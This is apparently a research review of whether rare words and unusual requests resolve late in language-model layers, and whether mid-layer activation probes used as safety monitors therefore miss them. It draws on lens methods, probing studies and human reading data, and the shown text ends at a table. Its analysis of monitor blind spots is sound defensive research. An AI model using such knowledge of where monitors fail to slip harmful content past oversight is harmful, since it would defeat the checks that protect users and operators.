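# Whether rare and unusual inputs resolve late in language models, and whether mid-layer safety monitors miss them

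## Layers, probes and the claim to be tested

A large language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost every current model is a transformer, a stack of layers, often several dozen, that each token passes through before the model makes a prediction. Companies that run these models want to catch dangerous requests, and one way that takes little compute is to train a small classifier on the numbers the model computes in its layers. Many of these safety monitors use a layer near the middle of the stack. Rare words and unusual requests might need more layers than ordinary text before a classifier can recognize them. If so, a monitor in the middle would systematically miss them, even if it worked well on everyday traffic.

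### How a token moves through the layers

A token enters the stack as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that the model stores for each item in its vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 items, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, a step that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

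$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes. The usual name for this running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers: whatever one layer adds stays there for all later ones, unless some later layer removes it. They saw hints that a few components do remove things, perhaps to free up room. So a fact about the input that is present halfway up will often still be present near the top, but nothing guarantees it.

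Within a layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector, and a small neural network processes each token separately. Attention can use only what the earlier tokens' vectors contain at that same layer, so information the model computes about a token at layer 30 is unavailable to later tokens at layer 20.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) per vocabulary item, and converts the scores into probabilities. To compare models of different sizes, we use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so 0 is the input and 1 is the output.

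### Reading a prediction before the end

Since all layers add to the same running total, one can take the vector from any of them and apply the final step to it straight away. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), did this with GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model already applies before its final step. The formula treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. In GPT-2, early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, a decent guess appeared somewhere in the middle, and the upper layers refined it.

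On other models the method can mislead. Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable out of GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and for two further models the top candidate was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. Layers at different depths encode the same information differently, and the skipped layers do not add zero on average. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

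$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities. This correction is important for any claim about lateness, because the plain logit lens can make a prediction look late when the middle layers already encode it, but differently from the final layer.

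Either lens can be used to measure a prediction's settling depth, the relative depth at which it reaches its final form. Predictions often settle late. In five of the six models in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. Word frequency also affects settling depth, since common words dominate the early guesses, as Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025).

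Predictions that settle early suggest a way to save computation. A transformer normally runs every layer for every token, so that, in the example of *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), the word "the" in a stock phrase costs as much as the last digit of a calculation. Early exit means stopping before the last layer when the answer already looks certain. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) traces the idea in language models to work from 2020, with refinements in 2022 to the rule for when to stop. A common rule, which *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses for questions with a fixed set of answers, takes the highest probability that any answer has at layer $\ell$,

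$$C_\ell = \max_k \, p_\ell(k \mid x),$$

and stops at the first layer where $C_\ell$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. A mid-layer monitor is a kind of early exit too. The model itself runs on to the top, but the verdict on the input uses only what the lower layers have computed.

### Reading a property of the input

The verdict comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors (its activations) as input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version. In the image networks it studied, the classes became easier to separate with every layer. Alain and Bengio attributed this to training, which requires the last layer to separate the classes. Training puts no such pressure on other properties, so they need not be easiest to separate at the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers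 of three models on a large set of text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

For a text of $n$ tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at the chosen layer, a simple linear probe averages over the tokens and flags the text if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right) > \tau .$$

This is the baseline in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes monitors for Google's model. The function $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the operator chooses the threshold $\tau$ afterwards, based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. A property is readable at a layer if a simple classifier like this one can recover it there. Whether it can depends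 on the probe's training examples as well as on the model.

A probe can read information from a model's layers before the model settles on its next-word prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed that processing falls into four overlapping stages. In the second, which ends around the halfway point, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final next-word prediction. Yet earlier probing studies that they cite found that the accuracy of probes for things like places and dates climbs steeply in this region. If the pattern holds generally, a late prediction is not evidence that a mid-layer monitor lacks the information it needs. However, the plain logit lens may understate early progress. Lad and colleagues also averaged over many tokens, which they concede could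 hide what happens to particular classes of token, and rare tokens are one such class.

*interpreting GPT* gives a small example that shows both measures. Its test passage used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the second occurrence, GPT-2 made "plasma" its top prediction only in the very last layers. At the first occurrence, the word remained unusually easy to recover from the vectors long after it had entered the stack. The model therefore predicted the word late, even though information about it as an input was present early on. This is one word in one old model, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

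### Rare, surprising, unfamiliar

"Rare" can mean different things here. Word frequency is how often a word or token occurs in a large body of text. Surprisal depends on context: it is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it,

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. The two tend to go together but need not. The second "plasma" is an infrequent word in a place where a reader would expect it, and "banana" is a common word that would be very surprising in a list of surgical instruments.

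An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent or scarce in the training data, and a probe's training data differs from that of the model it reads. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on conversations GPT-4o had written and tested them on material that included real medical notes. Such notes were unfamiliar to the probes, but probably not to Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probes read. If the probes failed on the notes, that would reflect the probes' training and give no reason to expect the model to need extra layers.

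### Measuring a miss

Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful input scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. At a false-positive rate of 20%, for example, a service with a million harmless requests a day would stop 200,000 of them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason and give more weight to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

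A more direct measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that score above $\tau$ when $\tau$ is set so that, say, 1% of harmless inputs do. This recall can be much lower than the AUROC. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about computer security in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Its AUROC was 0.962, but at the stricter of two preset thresholds it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests while flagging 2% of the harmless ones.

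Neither number would show that a monitor misses rare harmful inputs unless someone tested those inputs separately. If they made up 2% of harmful requests, a monitor that ranked every one of them below all harmless traffic would lose at most 0.02 of AUROC and two percentage points of recall.

### Why monitors read the middle

The standard argument for probes is that they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. A probe can also produce a result before the user sees any output. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues use only the prompt, and when Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had got past a model's safeguards, most detections came before the answer began.

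Both arguments support reading activations, but neither gives much reason to prefer the middle layers. The model computes the top layer's activations anyway, and a monitor there could still act before the first word of the answer appears, because the prompt must pass through every layer first. The better reason for using the middle layers is that probes tend to work well there, although Cunningham and colleagues report from early experiments that the quality of linear probes stayed high through the final layer. Developers can compare layers on validation examples and keep the best, but if those examples are mostly ordinary text, they will find the best layer for ordinary text, and a monitor there could still miss unusual inputs.

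### Four steps, each of which can fail

The claim that mid-layer monitors miss rare inputs because those inputs resolve late is really a chain of four:

1. Rare or unusual inputs resolve later than ordinary ones.
2. What resolves late includes the property that the monitor looks for.
3. The monitor reads before that point.
4. A later reading would have caught the input.

Some monitors, such as the probes of McKenzie and colleagues, are designed to detect high-stakes requests. One such request might come from a user who asks a chatbot for a cheerful note to get an aunt to sign the form that ends her usufruct, the right to live in, or draw income from, a property that belongs to someone else. The aunt could lose her home by signing. The request would be trivial if it said "magazine subscription" instead of "usufruct".

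The argument may fail at its first step, because a rare word may not resolve late. The model probably receives "usufruct" as several fragments, which some layer has to join. If the lowest layers do this, as they may for any long word, the meaning could be available at about the same depth as that of "mortgage". Alternatively, the word may have appeared so rarely in training that its meaning never becomes available, even in the last layers.

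Even if the word does cause delay, the delay may affect only the prediction of what comes next, such as a full stop, "rights" or a further clause, which is irrelevant to the monitor. Other words may also convey the property the monitor is looking for. If the user mentions that the aunt is 84 and has nowhere else to go, those plain words are enough to show the stakes. The second step therefore holds only where the property depends on the rare term.

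Even if a rare word resolves later than usual, it may still resolve early enough for the monitor. If "mortgage" becomes readable at a relative depth of 0.2 and "usufruct" at 0.4, a monitor at 0.5 can detect both. Some monitors also don't depend on a single depth. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a probe that uses activations from all layers. But if the meaning becomes readable only at 0.7, a monitor at 0.5 cannot recover it from the rest of the prompt, because attention at that depth has no access to what later layers compute. A monitor that also scores the model's answer can still detect the meaning there. Once the note mentions giving up the right to live in the house, those ordinary words are processed from the first layer as new tokens and can be read at the middle layers, though the model has already written part of the note by then.

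The last step is the easiest to overlook. A probe at depth 0.9 might do no better than the one at 0.5. The model may have learned little about the word, or the upper layers may have replaced their description of the request with a prediction of the next word. The probe's training examples may also have contained no property law, so that its weights $w$ do not respond to this kind of stake at any depth. More varied training examples might fix that.

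### Late signals and weak signals

A signal is late if it is poor in the middle layers and good in later ones, and weak if it is poor in every layer. A single mid-layer monitor misses the input in both cases, so its results can't distinguish a late signal from a weak one.

Distinguishing a late signal from a weak one requires a second probe. Suppose a mid-depth monitor catches 80% of ordinary high-stakes requests but only 50% of those whose stakes depend on a rare term. A second probe is then trained on the same examples at a relative depth of 0.85, with a threshold that flags the same share of harmless inputs. If it catches 78% of the rare-term requests, the signal was late. If it catches 52%, the signal is weak, and nearly all of the gap has some cause other than depth.

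Cunningham and colleagues note that a probe which averages over all tokens does worse on long prompts, because the other tokens dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage. Averaging would have this effect at any layer. They instead scored each token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value.

The comparison has to hold the false-positive rate equal, because adding a second probe and letting it raise further alarms will increase recall even if depth plays no role. Two probes with the same overall recall may also catch different inputs, so the test should measure the share of harmful inputs that the middle probe misses and the later one catches. Depth may not explain all of that share. Kramár and colleagues found that probes, especially non-linear ones, vary considerably with the random seed used in training, so even two probes at the same layer will disagree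 on some inputs. A fair test would therefore train a second probe at the middle layer as well, and attribute to depth only how many more of the missed inputs the later probe catches than this second probe does.

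## Human readers: the cost of rare and surprising words

People read rare words more slowly than common ones, but a standard transformer runs the same number of layers for every token. Only the layer at which a prediction settles or a property becomes readable can vary. Since 2025, several groups have compared reading times and brain signals with individual layers of language models. Their results only partly support the idea that rare words need more layers, as they need more reading time, and one result suggests the opposite.

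### Slower reading and larger brain responses

Much of the evidence on reading comes from eye tracking. First fixation duration is how long the eyes rest on a word when they first land on it. Gaze duration adds any further fixations before the eyes leave the word, and total reading time also includes later returns. A simpler method is self-paced reading, in which people press a button to reveal each word. With either method, some of the slowdown a word causes appears on the words after it, an effect called spillover. Spillover affects eye tracking less, as Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues note in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023).

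Readers spend longer on infrequent words and are slower to recognise them in isolation, for example when deciding quickly whether a string of letters is a word. Context also affects processing time. Shain (2024) gives an example in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*. The rarer word "cauldron" takes longer to process than "beer" after "She purchased a", but it can take less time after "She stirred the boiling", where it is more predictable.

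Words that are unexpected in context, such as "ladder" after "He stirred his coffee with a", also produce a larger brain response. Electrodes on the scalp pick up this response, called the N400, as a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. Readers' eyes usually move to the next word sooner, after about 200 milliseconds, according to Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. Fixation times may therefore capture only the early part of how a reader processes a word.

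### Surprisal as the measure of effort

In 2001 John Hale proposed that the effort a word takes depends on its surprisal, and in 2008 Roger Levy gave a reason why it should. Suppose a reader has a probability for every possible interpretation $T$ of the sentence. A new word rules out the interpretations that had a different word in that place. The reader then scales up the remaining ones by dividing each by the probability of the new word, so that they again add up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution has moved, then comes out as exactly the word's surprisal:

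$$\sum_T p(T \mid w_{\le t}) \,\log \frac{p(T \mid w_{\le t})}{p(T \mid w_{<t})} = -\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Surprisal theory predicts that a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes longer to read than one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The less likely word has 2.3 nats more surprisal, the same difference as between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, so the increase in reading time should also be the same. If readers merely got a head start on words they expected, reading time would instead fall in proportion to probability, and the two rare words would take about equally long because readers would prepare for neither.

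Smith and Levy (2013) found the logarithmic pattern across a millionfold range of probabilities. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, tested it on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. Reading times kept rising beyond a surprisal of four nats (a probability of about 2%), where the head-start account predicts that they level off. An effect linear in surprisal predicted unseen data better overall than one linear in probability, and better than steeper or flatter curves. In one exception, a steeper curve did better with probabilities from GPT-3, but GPT-3 predicted reading times less well than the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters.

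The strongest contrary result came from Brothers and Kuperberg's 2021 paper, *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*. In a self-paced reading experiment with purpose-written sentences, they found that reading time changed linearly with a word's probability. Shain and colleagues reanalysed the data using GPT-2's probabilities, and the results favoured a logarithmic effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a 2026 eye-tracking replication by Buggy and colleagues that also found a logarithmic effect.

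Surprisal does not explain all reading difficulty. In a garden-path sentence, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers follow a likely grammatical analysis until a later word rules it out. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) recounts how Van Schijndel and Linzen converted surprisal into predicted reading times for three such constructions. The predicted slowdowns were much smaller than the real ones, and no single conversion rate could have fitted all three constructions.

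### Whether rarity has a cost of its own

Rare words are usually also improbable in context, so surprisal could explain the frequency effect. In that case, a reader who fully expected a rare word would spend no extra time on it. Alternatively, retrieving a word from memory could be a separate process that takes longer for rare words, however predictable they are.

*Lexical Retrieval and Probabilistic Inference Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (Shain, 2023) reports that controlled experiments have generally favoured separate effects of word frequency and predictability, while studies of natural reading have given mixed results. Shain's 2019 paper, *A large-scale study of the effects of word frequency and predictability*, found no effect of frequency beyond that of predictability in three large corpora, but Shain's 2024 paper with the "cauldron" example concluded that the two have separate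 effects in natural reading too. Shain and colleagues also count frequency among the influences on difficulty that do not depend on surprisal.

The evidence now leans towards an effect of word frequency on reading time that is separate from surprisal, though the surprisal estimates leave some doubt. Researchers get these estimates from language models, and large models assign infrequent words higher probabilities than people do. If a model underestimates how surprising a rare word is to a human reader, the unexplained slowdown will appear in the regression as an effect of frequency.

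Tests of the claim about layers therefore need to separate rarity from surprise. A word could slow a reader because it is unexpected, hard to retrieve from memory, or both, and neither difficulty necessarily applies to a model.

### Fast measures, slow measures and layers

Kuribayashi and colleagues computed surprisal at every layer of 21 open models, using the logit lens and, for 14 of them, the tuned lens. They added each layer's surprisal to a regression that already included word length, word frequency and the properties of the two preceding words. The gain in log-likelihood measures how much that layer helps explain the human data. Those data covered gaze duration, self-paced reading, the N400 and the Maze task, in which people choose between two possible next words. The Maze task requires readers to process a word fully before moving on, so responses should reflect more of that processing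 than gaze duration does.

The table gives some of their tuned-lens results, averaged over models. Values are gains in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Human measure and text | Lowest fifth of layers | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | 17.10 | 16.32 | 15.39 | 13.53 | 10.49 |
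| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 16.88 | 14.53 | 11.36 | 8.14 | 6.32 |
| Maze, Natural Stories | 9.70 | 17.56 | 24.15 | 32.86 | 39.63 |
| N400, UCL corpus | 11.31 | 6.12 | 16.19 | 29.49 | 37.11 |
| N400, ZuCo corpus | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The two Natural Stories rows are the most informative, because people read the same text and only the task differed. The lowest layers best fit the quick measure, and the highest layers best fit the slow one. But on one set of constructed sentences, the last fifth of the layers best fit even gaze durations. Exploratory tests with further measures, such as second-pass gaze duration, also did not confirm the link between slow responses and late layers.

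Neuroscience News reports a similar finding from a study that used electrodes on the brain's surface to record activity while people listened to a 30-minute story. Deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 matched later activity in the brain's language regions.

Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that layers differ in how much context they use. Surprisal computed from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone, while surprisal from later layers is closer to that of a large model that uses the whole text. People reading at speed may also rely mainly on nearby words. The match between early layers and fast reading would then reflect limited context rather than processing time, and it would be weak evidence about whether a hard word needs more layers than an easy one.

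In their analysis of individual words in the Dundee corpus, using the best inner layer instead of the last one reduced the error in predicting reading times most for infrequent and long words. The last layer makes many rare words look easier than readers find them, so human reading times for these words fit the model's earlier predictions better than its later ones. Upper layers therefore seem to add knowledge that helps predict rare words, which fits the idea that such predictions improve late.

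Garden-path sentences show a different alignment. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) found that shallow layers better capture natural reading, while deeper layers better capture difficulty in challenging constructions, as summarised in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026). The change in a word's probability between the first and last layers also helped to predict how much readers slowed down. An unusual sentence structure may therefore be a better example of late processing than an unusual word.

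Hayakawa and Saggion studied people reading English as a second language, for whom more of the words are unfamiliar. They calculated the average relative depth of the layers, weighting each layer by how much its surprisal helped to predict gaze duration. For readers with small vocabularies, this average was deeper in 10 of 12 models, but the mean difference was only 0.024, or less than one layer in a model with 32. The difference was 0.115 in Gemma 3 4B, and without that model the mean would be about 0.015. The difference nearly vanished for total gaze duration.

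Surprisal reduces the layer to one number. In *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues instead predicted reading times from the full vectors, taken at the word itself rather than at the position before it. In English, vectors from early layers predicted first fixation and gaze duration better than surprisal did, but surprisal was better for total reading time. Results varied in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, where surprisal or another single-number measure often did as well as the vectors or better. So at least some information relevant to a reader's first response is available in early layers. However, a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries can fit many things, and other researchers have found that vectors from untrained networks achieve much of the same fit.

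### Where a word's surprisal changes

None of these studies measured whether an individual word that the model resolves later takes people longer to read. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested this directly. For each word they used the tuned lens to read its surprisal $s_i$ after every layer $i$ of a model with $L$ layers, with $s_0$ read from the input vector. If $c_i = |s_i - s_{i-1}|$ is the size of the change at layer $i$, their measure, the word's resolution depth, is

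$$D = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \left(i-\tfrac12\right) c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

A word's resolution depth is the average relative depth at which its surprisal changes, with large changes counting for more. For example, two words in a four-layer model might both start with a surprisal of 10 and end at 4. If the first word's surprisal goes through 10, 5, 4, 4, 4, its resolution depth is 0.17. If the second's goes through 10, 10, 9, 8, 4, its resolution depth is 0.75.

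Resolution depth differs from the point where a prediction reaches its final form. In the ten models Riccio and Maturo used, from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the median resolution depth was between 0.38 and 0.50, but most words reached 90% of their change only in the last fifth of the layers.

The analysis covered 81,957 words from eight English corpora. The baseline regressions included the final surprisal, word length and frequency, the size of the change across layers, and the most useful inner layer. Adding resolution depth for the current and preceding words improved predictions on unseen text by 0.26 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per word, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Words that the models resolved later took people longer to read, as did the words after them.

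Resolution depth has a very small effect on reading time. It improves the regression's fit by 0.26 millinats per word, about 2% of the 12.05 millinats gained from final-layer surprisal. Over 1,000 words, the gain from resolution depth makes the observed reading times about 1.3 times as likely under the regression, compared with about 170,000 times for surprisal. Even for GPT-2 on the OneStop corpus, one of the most favourable cases, an increase of one standard deviation in resolution depth lengthened the time before readers moved past the word by 0.6% to 1.3%, or about 1.5 to 3 milliseconds on a word that takes 250 milliseconds.

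The gain is also uneven. GPT-2 gains only on OneStop and Pythia only on Natural Stories, while GECO, a whole Agatha Christie novel and the largest corpus, shows almost no gain. When Riccio and Maturo treated the corpora as a sample from many possible ones, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the problem is that adding a predictor makes a regression slightly worse on new text unless the predictor carries information. To allow for this, they shuffled the order of the layers and recomputed the measure. The true order beat the shuffled one in seven of the eight corpora, so the effect is probably real, though hard to exploit. The result also depends on the tuned lens, and the released lenses they used have known quality problems.

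Riccio and Maturo grouped words by final surprisal and compared the latest-resolving fifth of each group with the earliest-resolving fifth. The late words were shorter in 74 of the 80 combinations of corpus and model and more frequent in 65, which does not fit the simple explanation that rare words resolve late. In OneStop under GPT-2 XL, the most common late words of medium surprisal included "and", "in", "a" and "to". Words like these often begin a phrase, and whether one comes next may depend on more context than the words immediately before it.

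Rare words may still resolve later on average because they tend to be surprising. Resolution depth rose with surprisal in 79 of the 80 combinations, though the rank correlation never exceeded 0.44. But rarity itself does not seem to be the cause, because among equally surprising words, the common ones more often resolve late. A test that compared rare with common words and ignored surprisal would miss this.

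### Rare words in one reader's brain signals

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, compared brain signals with vectors from the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The brain signals were EEG, which records voltages on the scalp and is the same technique that shows the N400. One participant read stories and newspaper articles, one word at a time, for about 51 hours. For each layer, the researchers trained a decoder to match half a second of EEG to the model's vector for the word on the screen. They measured how much more often than chance the right word appeared among the decoder's top ten candidates from the same passage.

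The decoder matched frequent words best at layers 1 and 2, where it beat chance by 17.5 percentage points. For rare words, its margin over chance was 3.3 points with the input vectors and rose to 12.6 at layer 8. The margin stayed above 10 points through layer 20 (relative depths of about 0.25 to 0.6) and fell to 6.9 at the last layer. This version of the decoder could also use the EEG from earlier words. A version restricted to the EEG of a single word did best on rare words at layer 15, a relative depth of 0.47.

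Here the match is best at a later layer for rare words than for frequent ones, but that layer is still in the middle of the model, where many safety monitors read. The match is worse at the top layers. If a harmful property followed the same course, the first step of the argument would hold but the third would fail.

The evidence is limited, in part because it comes from a single participant. "Rare" meant the least frequent third of words by their counts in the test texts, which were ordinary fiction and news, so few were probably as obscure as "usufruct". Splitting words into fragments may also account for some of the delay. Marquardt and colleagues used the vector of each word's last fragment, which contains no information about the earlier fragments before the first layer. A long rare word could therefore match poorly in the lowest layers simply because the model has not yet combined its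 fragments. The decoder also cannot detect a meaning that a layer encodes if that meaning leaves no trace in the EEG.

### From reading time to depth

Resolution depth might predict reading time because some predictions require more computation in both people and models. Riccio and Maturo also consider whether the change in probabilities across layers simply helps to estimate a human reader's expectations, since no single layer's probabilities match them exactly. The average surprisal over all layers, which ignores their order, also improves predictions of reading times, by 0.14 millinats. Adding resolution depth improves them by another 0.10, which is not statistically significant. An experiment to decide between the explanations would have to vary the amount of computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability the same.

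Even the more interesting explanation would have little bearing on monitors, because it concerns a prediction made before the model reads the word. In the request about the aunt, the resolution depth of "usufruct" would describe how the model gets from "sign the form that ends her" to a probability for that word. A monitor depends on what the model computes after reading the word. Tsipidi and colleagues and Marquardt and colleagues used vectors from the word itself, and both groups found useful information in early or middle layers.

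Human reading therefore gives some reason to expect that models settle on predictions of surprising words in later layers, but much less reason to expect that a probe at half depth can't detect the content of a rare word. A long reading time also doesn't mean that the reader eventually understands the word. Someone who has never met the word "usufruct" may reread it twice and still not know what it means. The counterpart in a model is a weak signal, which a monitor in a later layer would miss too.

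## When a model settles on a rare next word

Reading times give only indirect evidence about a model's layers. A lens can test directly whether rare words become the top prediction in later layers than common words do. Two studies ran this test on a total of nine open models. Both found a delay, but only one separated the effect of a word's frequency from that of other factors that affect how predictable it is.

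### Common words as default guesses

Gupta and colleagues took passages from English Wikipedia, cut them off at random points and gave them to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used the tuned lens to read the top-ranked next token after each layer. They also ranked each model's vocabulary by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens, such as "the", make up 23 to 25% of the text. The next 90 make up 16 to 20%, and the next 900 make up 16 to 21%. Tens of thousands of other tokens make up the remaining 35 to 40%.

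In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the top thousand rose from about 10% of the first-layer guesses to roughly 40% of the final predictions. Almost 80% of the first-layer guesses from the top ten differed from the model's final prediction, as did nearly all of those from outside the top thousand. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

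If the ten most common tokens make up 75% of first-layer guesses and a fifth of those guesses are final, then one of these tokens is already the final prediction after one layer in roughly 15% of passages. These tokens are the final prediction in about 33% of passages, so nearly half of those predictions are in place after the first layer, compared with almost none of the predictions outside the thousand most common tokens.

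Gupta and colleagues argue that the early layers rely on word frequency because they have gathered too little context to do better. A layer that predicted "the" for every passage would be right whenever the answer was "the", without using the passage at all. Common words therefore settle early partly because they happen to match these frequency-based predictions, which rare words can't do. So the early settling of common words does not mean that the model works them out sooner.

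### What else differs between common and rare words

Gupta and colleagues also sorted the final predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages per category and model. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, final predictions that were determiners, such as "the" or "this", first became the lens's top-ranked token near layer 5, a relative depth of about 0.16. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20, or 0.63. At layer 10, the top-ranked token already matched the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. The ordering was the same when they measured the last time a token took first place instead of the first time.

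These results don't show how much of the difference is due to frequency. Function words are common, but they also belong to a small set, and grammar often determines where they go. Riccio and Maturo found the opposite pattern in resolution depth once they compared words of equal surprisal. The two findings are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues did not hold surprisal equal, and a function word is usually less surprising than a noun.

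Their test of factual recall separates rarity from predictability a little better. They asked for facts whose answers were one, two or three tokens long and kept the cases that the model got right. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction around layer 27 (0.84 of the model's depth), the second around layer 20 (0.63) and the third around layer 12 (0.38). In an answer like "New York City", "City" is easy to predict after "New York". One-token answers became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. This gap between one-token and longer answers disappeared when the model recalled a wrong fact, so it doesn't hold for long answers in general.

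A rare word that the tokenizer splits into fragments should behave similarly. The later fragments of "usufruct" may be uncommon tokens, but few continuations are possible once the word has begun, so they could settle early. The choice of whether to begin the word would settle late. This evidence suggests that a token's predictability in context affects its settling depth at least as much as its rarity does.

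The position of the relevant information in the prompt can also delay when a model settles on an answer, even if the answer's words are ordinary. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens on questions whose answer was in one of several documents. When that document was in the middle of a long prompt, the right answer became the top prediction at about the same layer as when the document was elsewhere, but it took many more layers to stay there.

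The work of Gupta and colleagues also has a selection effect, because they tracked the token that the model finally predicted. If a word surprises the model, its final prediction is some other token, and the surprising word is not counted. The rare words in their data are therefore ones the model expected, whereas the unusual requests that might escape a monitor would often contain words the model did not expect.

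### Changing only the frequency

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removed most of these confounds by using meaningless text. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. Grammar and world knowledge don't help, and the rule is the same whichever words are used.

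All the words in each prompt came from one frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often every token occurs in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models, and divided the range into bands that each span a factor of about 3.5. A typical word in the "very high" band is about 40 times as common as one in the "low" band. They used only lower-case, single-token words and matched the bands for word length, which left 703 words in each of four bands. A fifth band of even rarer words had only 97 suitable words, so they left it out of the main analysis.

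In all five models, the logit lens showed the output converging on its final prediction later for rare words. It converged at relative depths of 0.78 to 0.90 for low-frequency words and 0.61 to 0.72 for high-frequency ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a gap of about 0.06 of the model's depth (less than half a layer) in the smallest model and 0.29 (seven layers) in the largest. They also trained tuned lenses and used both methods to compare the low-frequency band with the very-high-frequency one. The last two columns of this table give the gaps as fractions of the model's depth.

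| Model | Layers | Correct answers, low band | Gap, logit lens | Gap, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 30.1% | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 92.9% | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 98.2% | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 97.6% | 0.111 | 0.138 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 95.9% | 0.277 | 0.209 |

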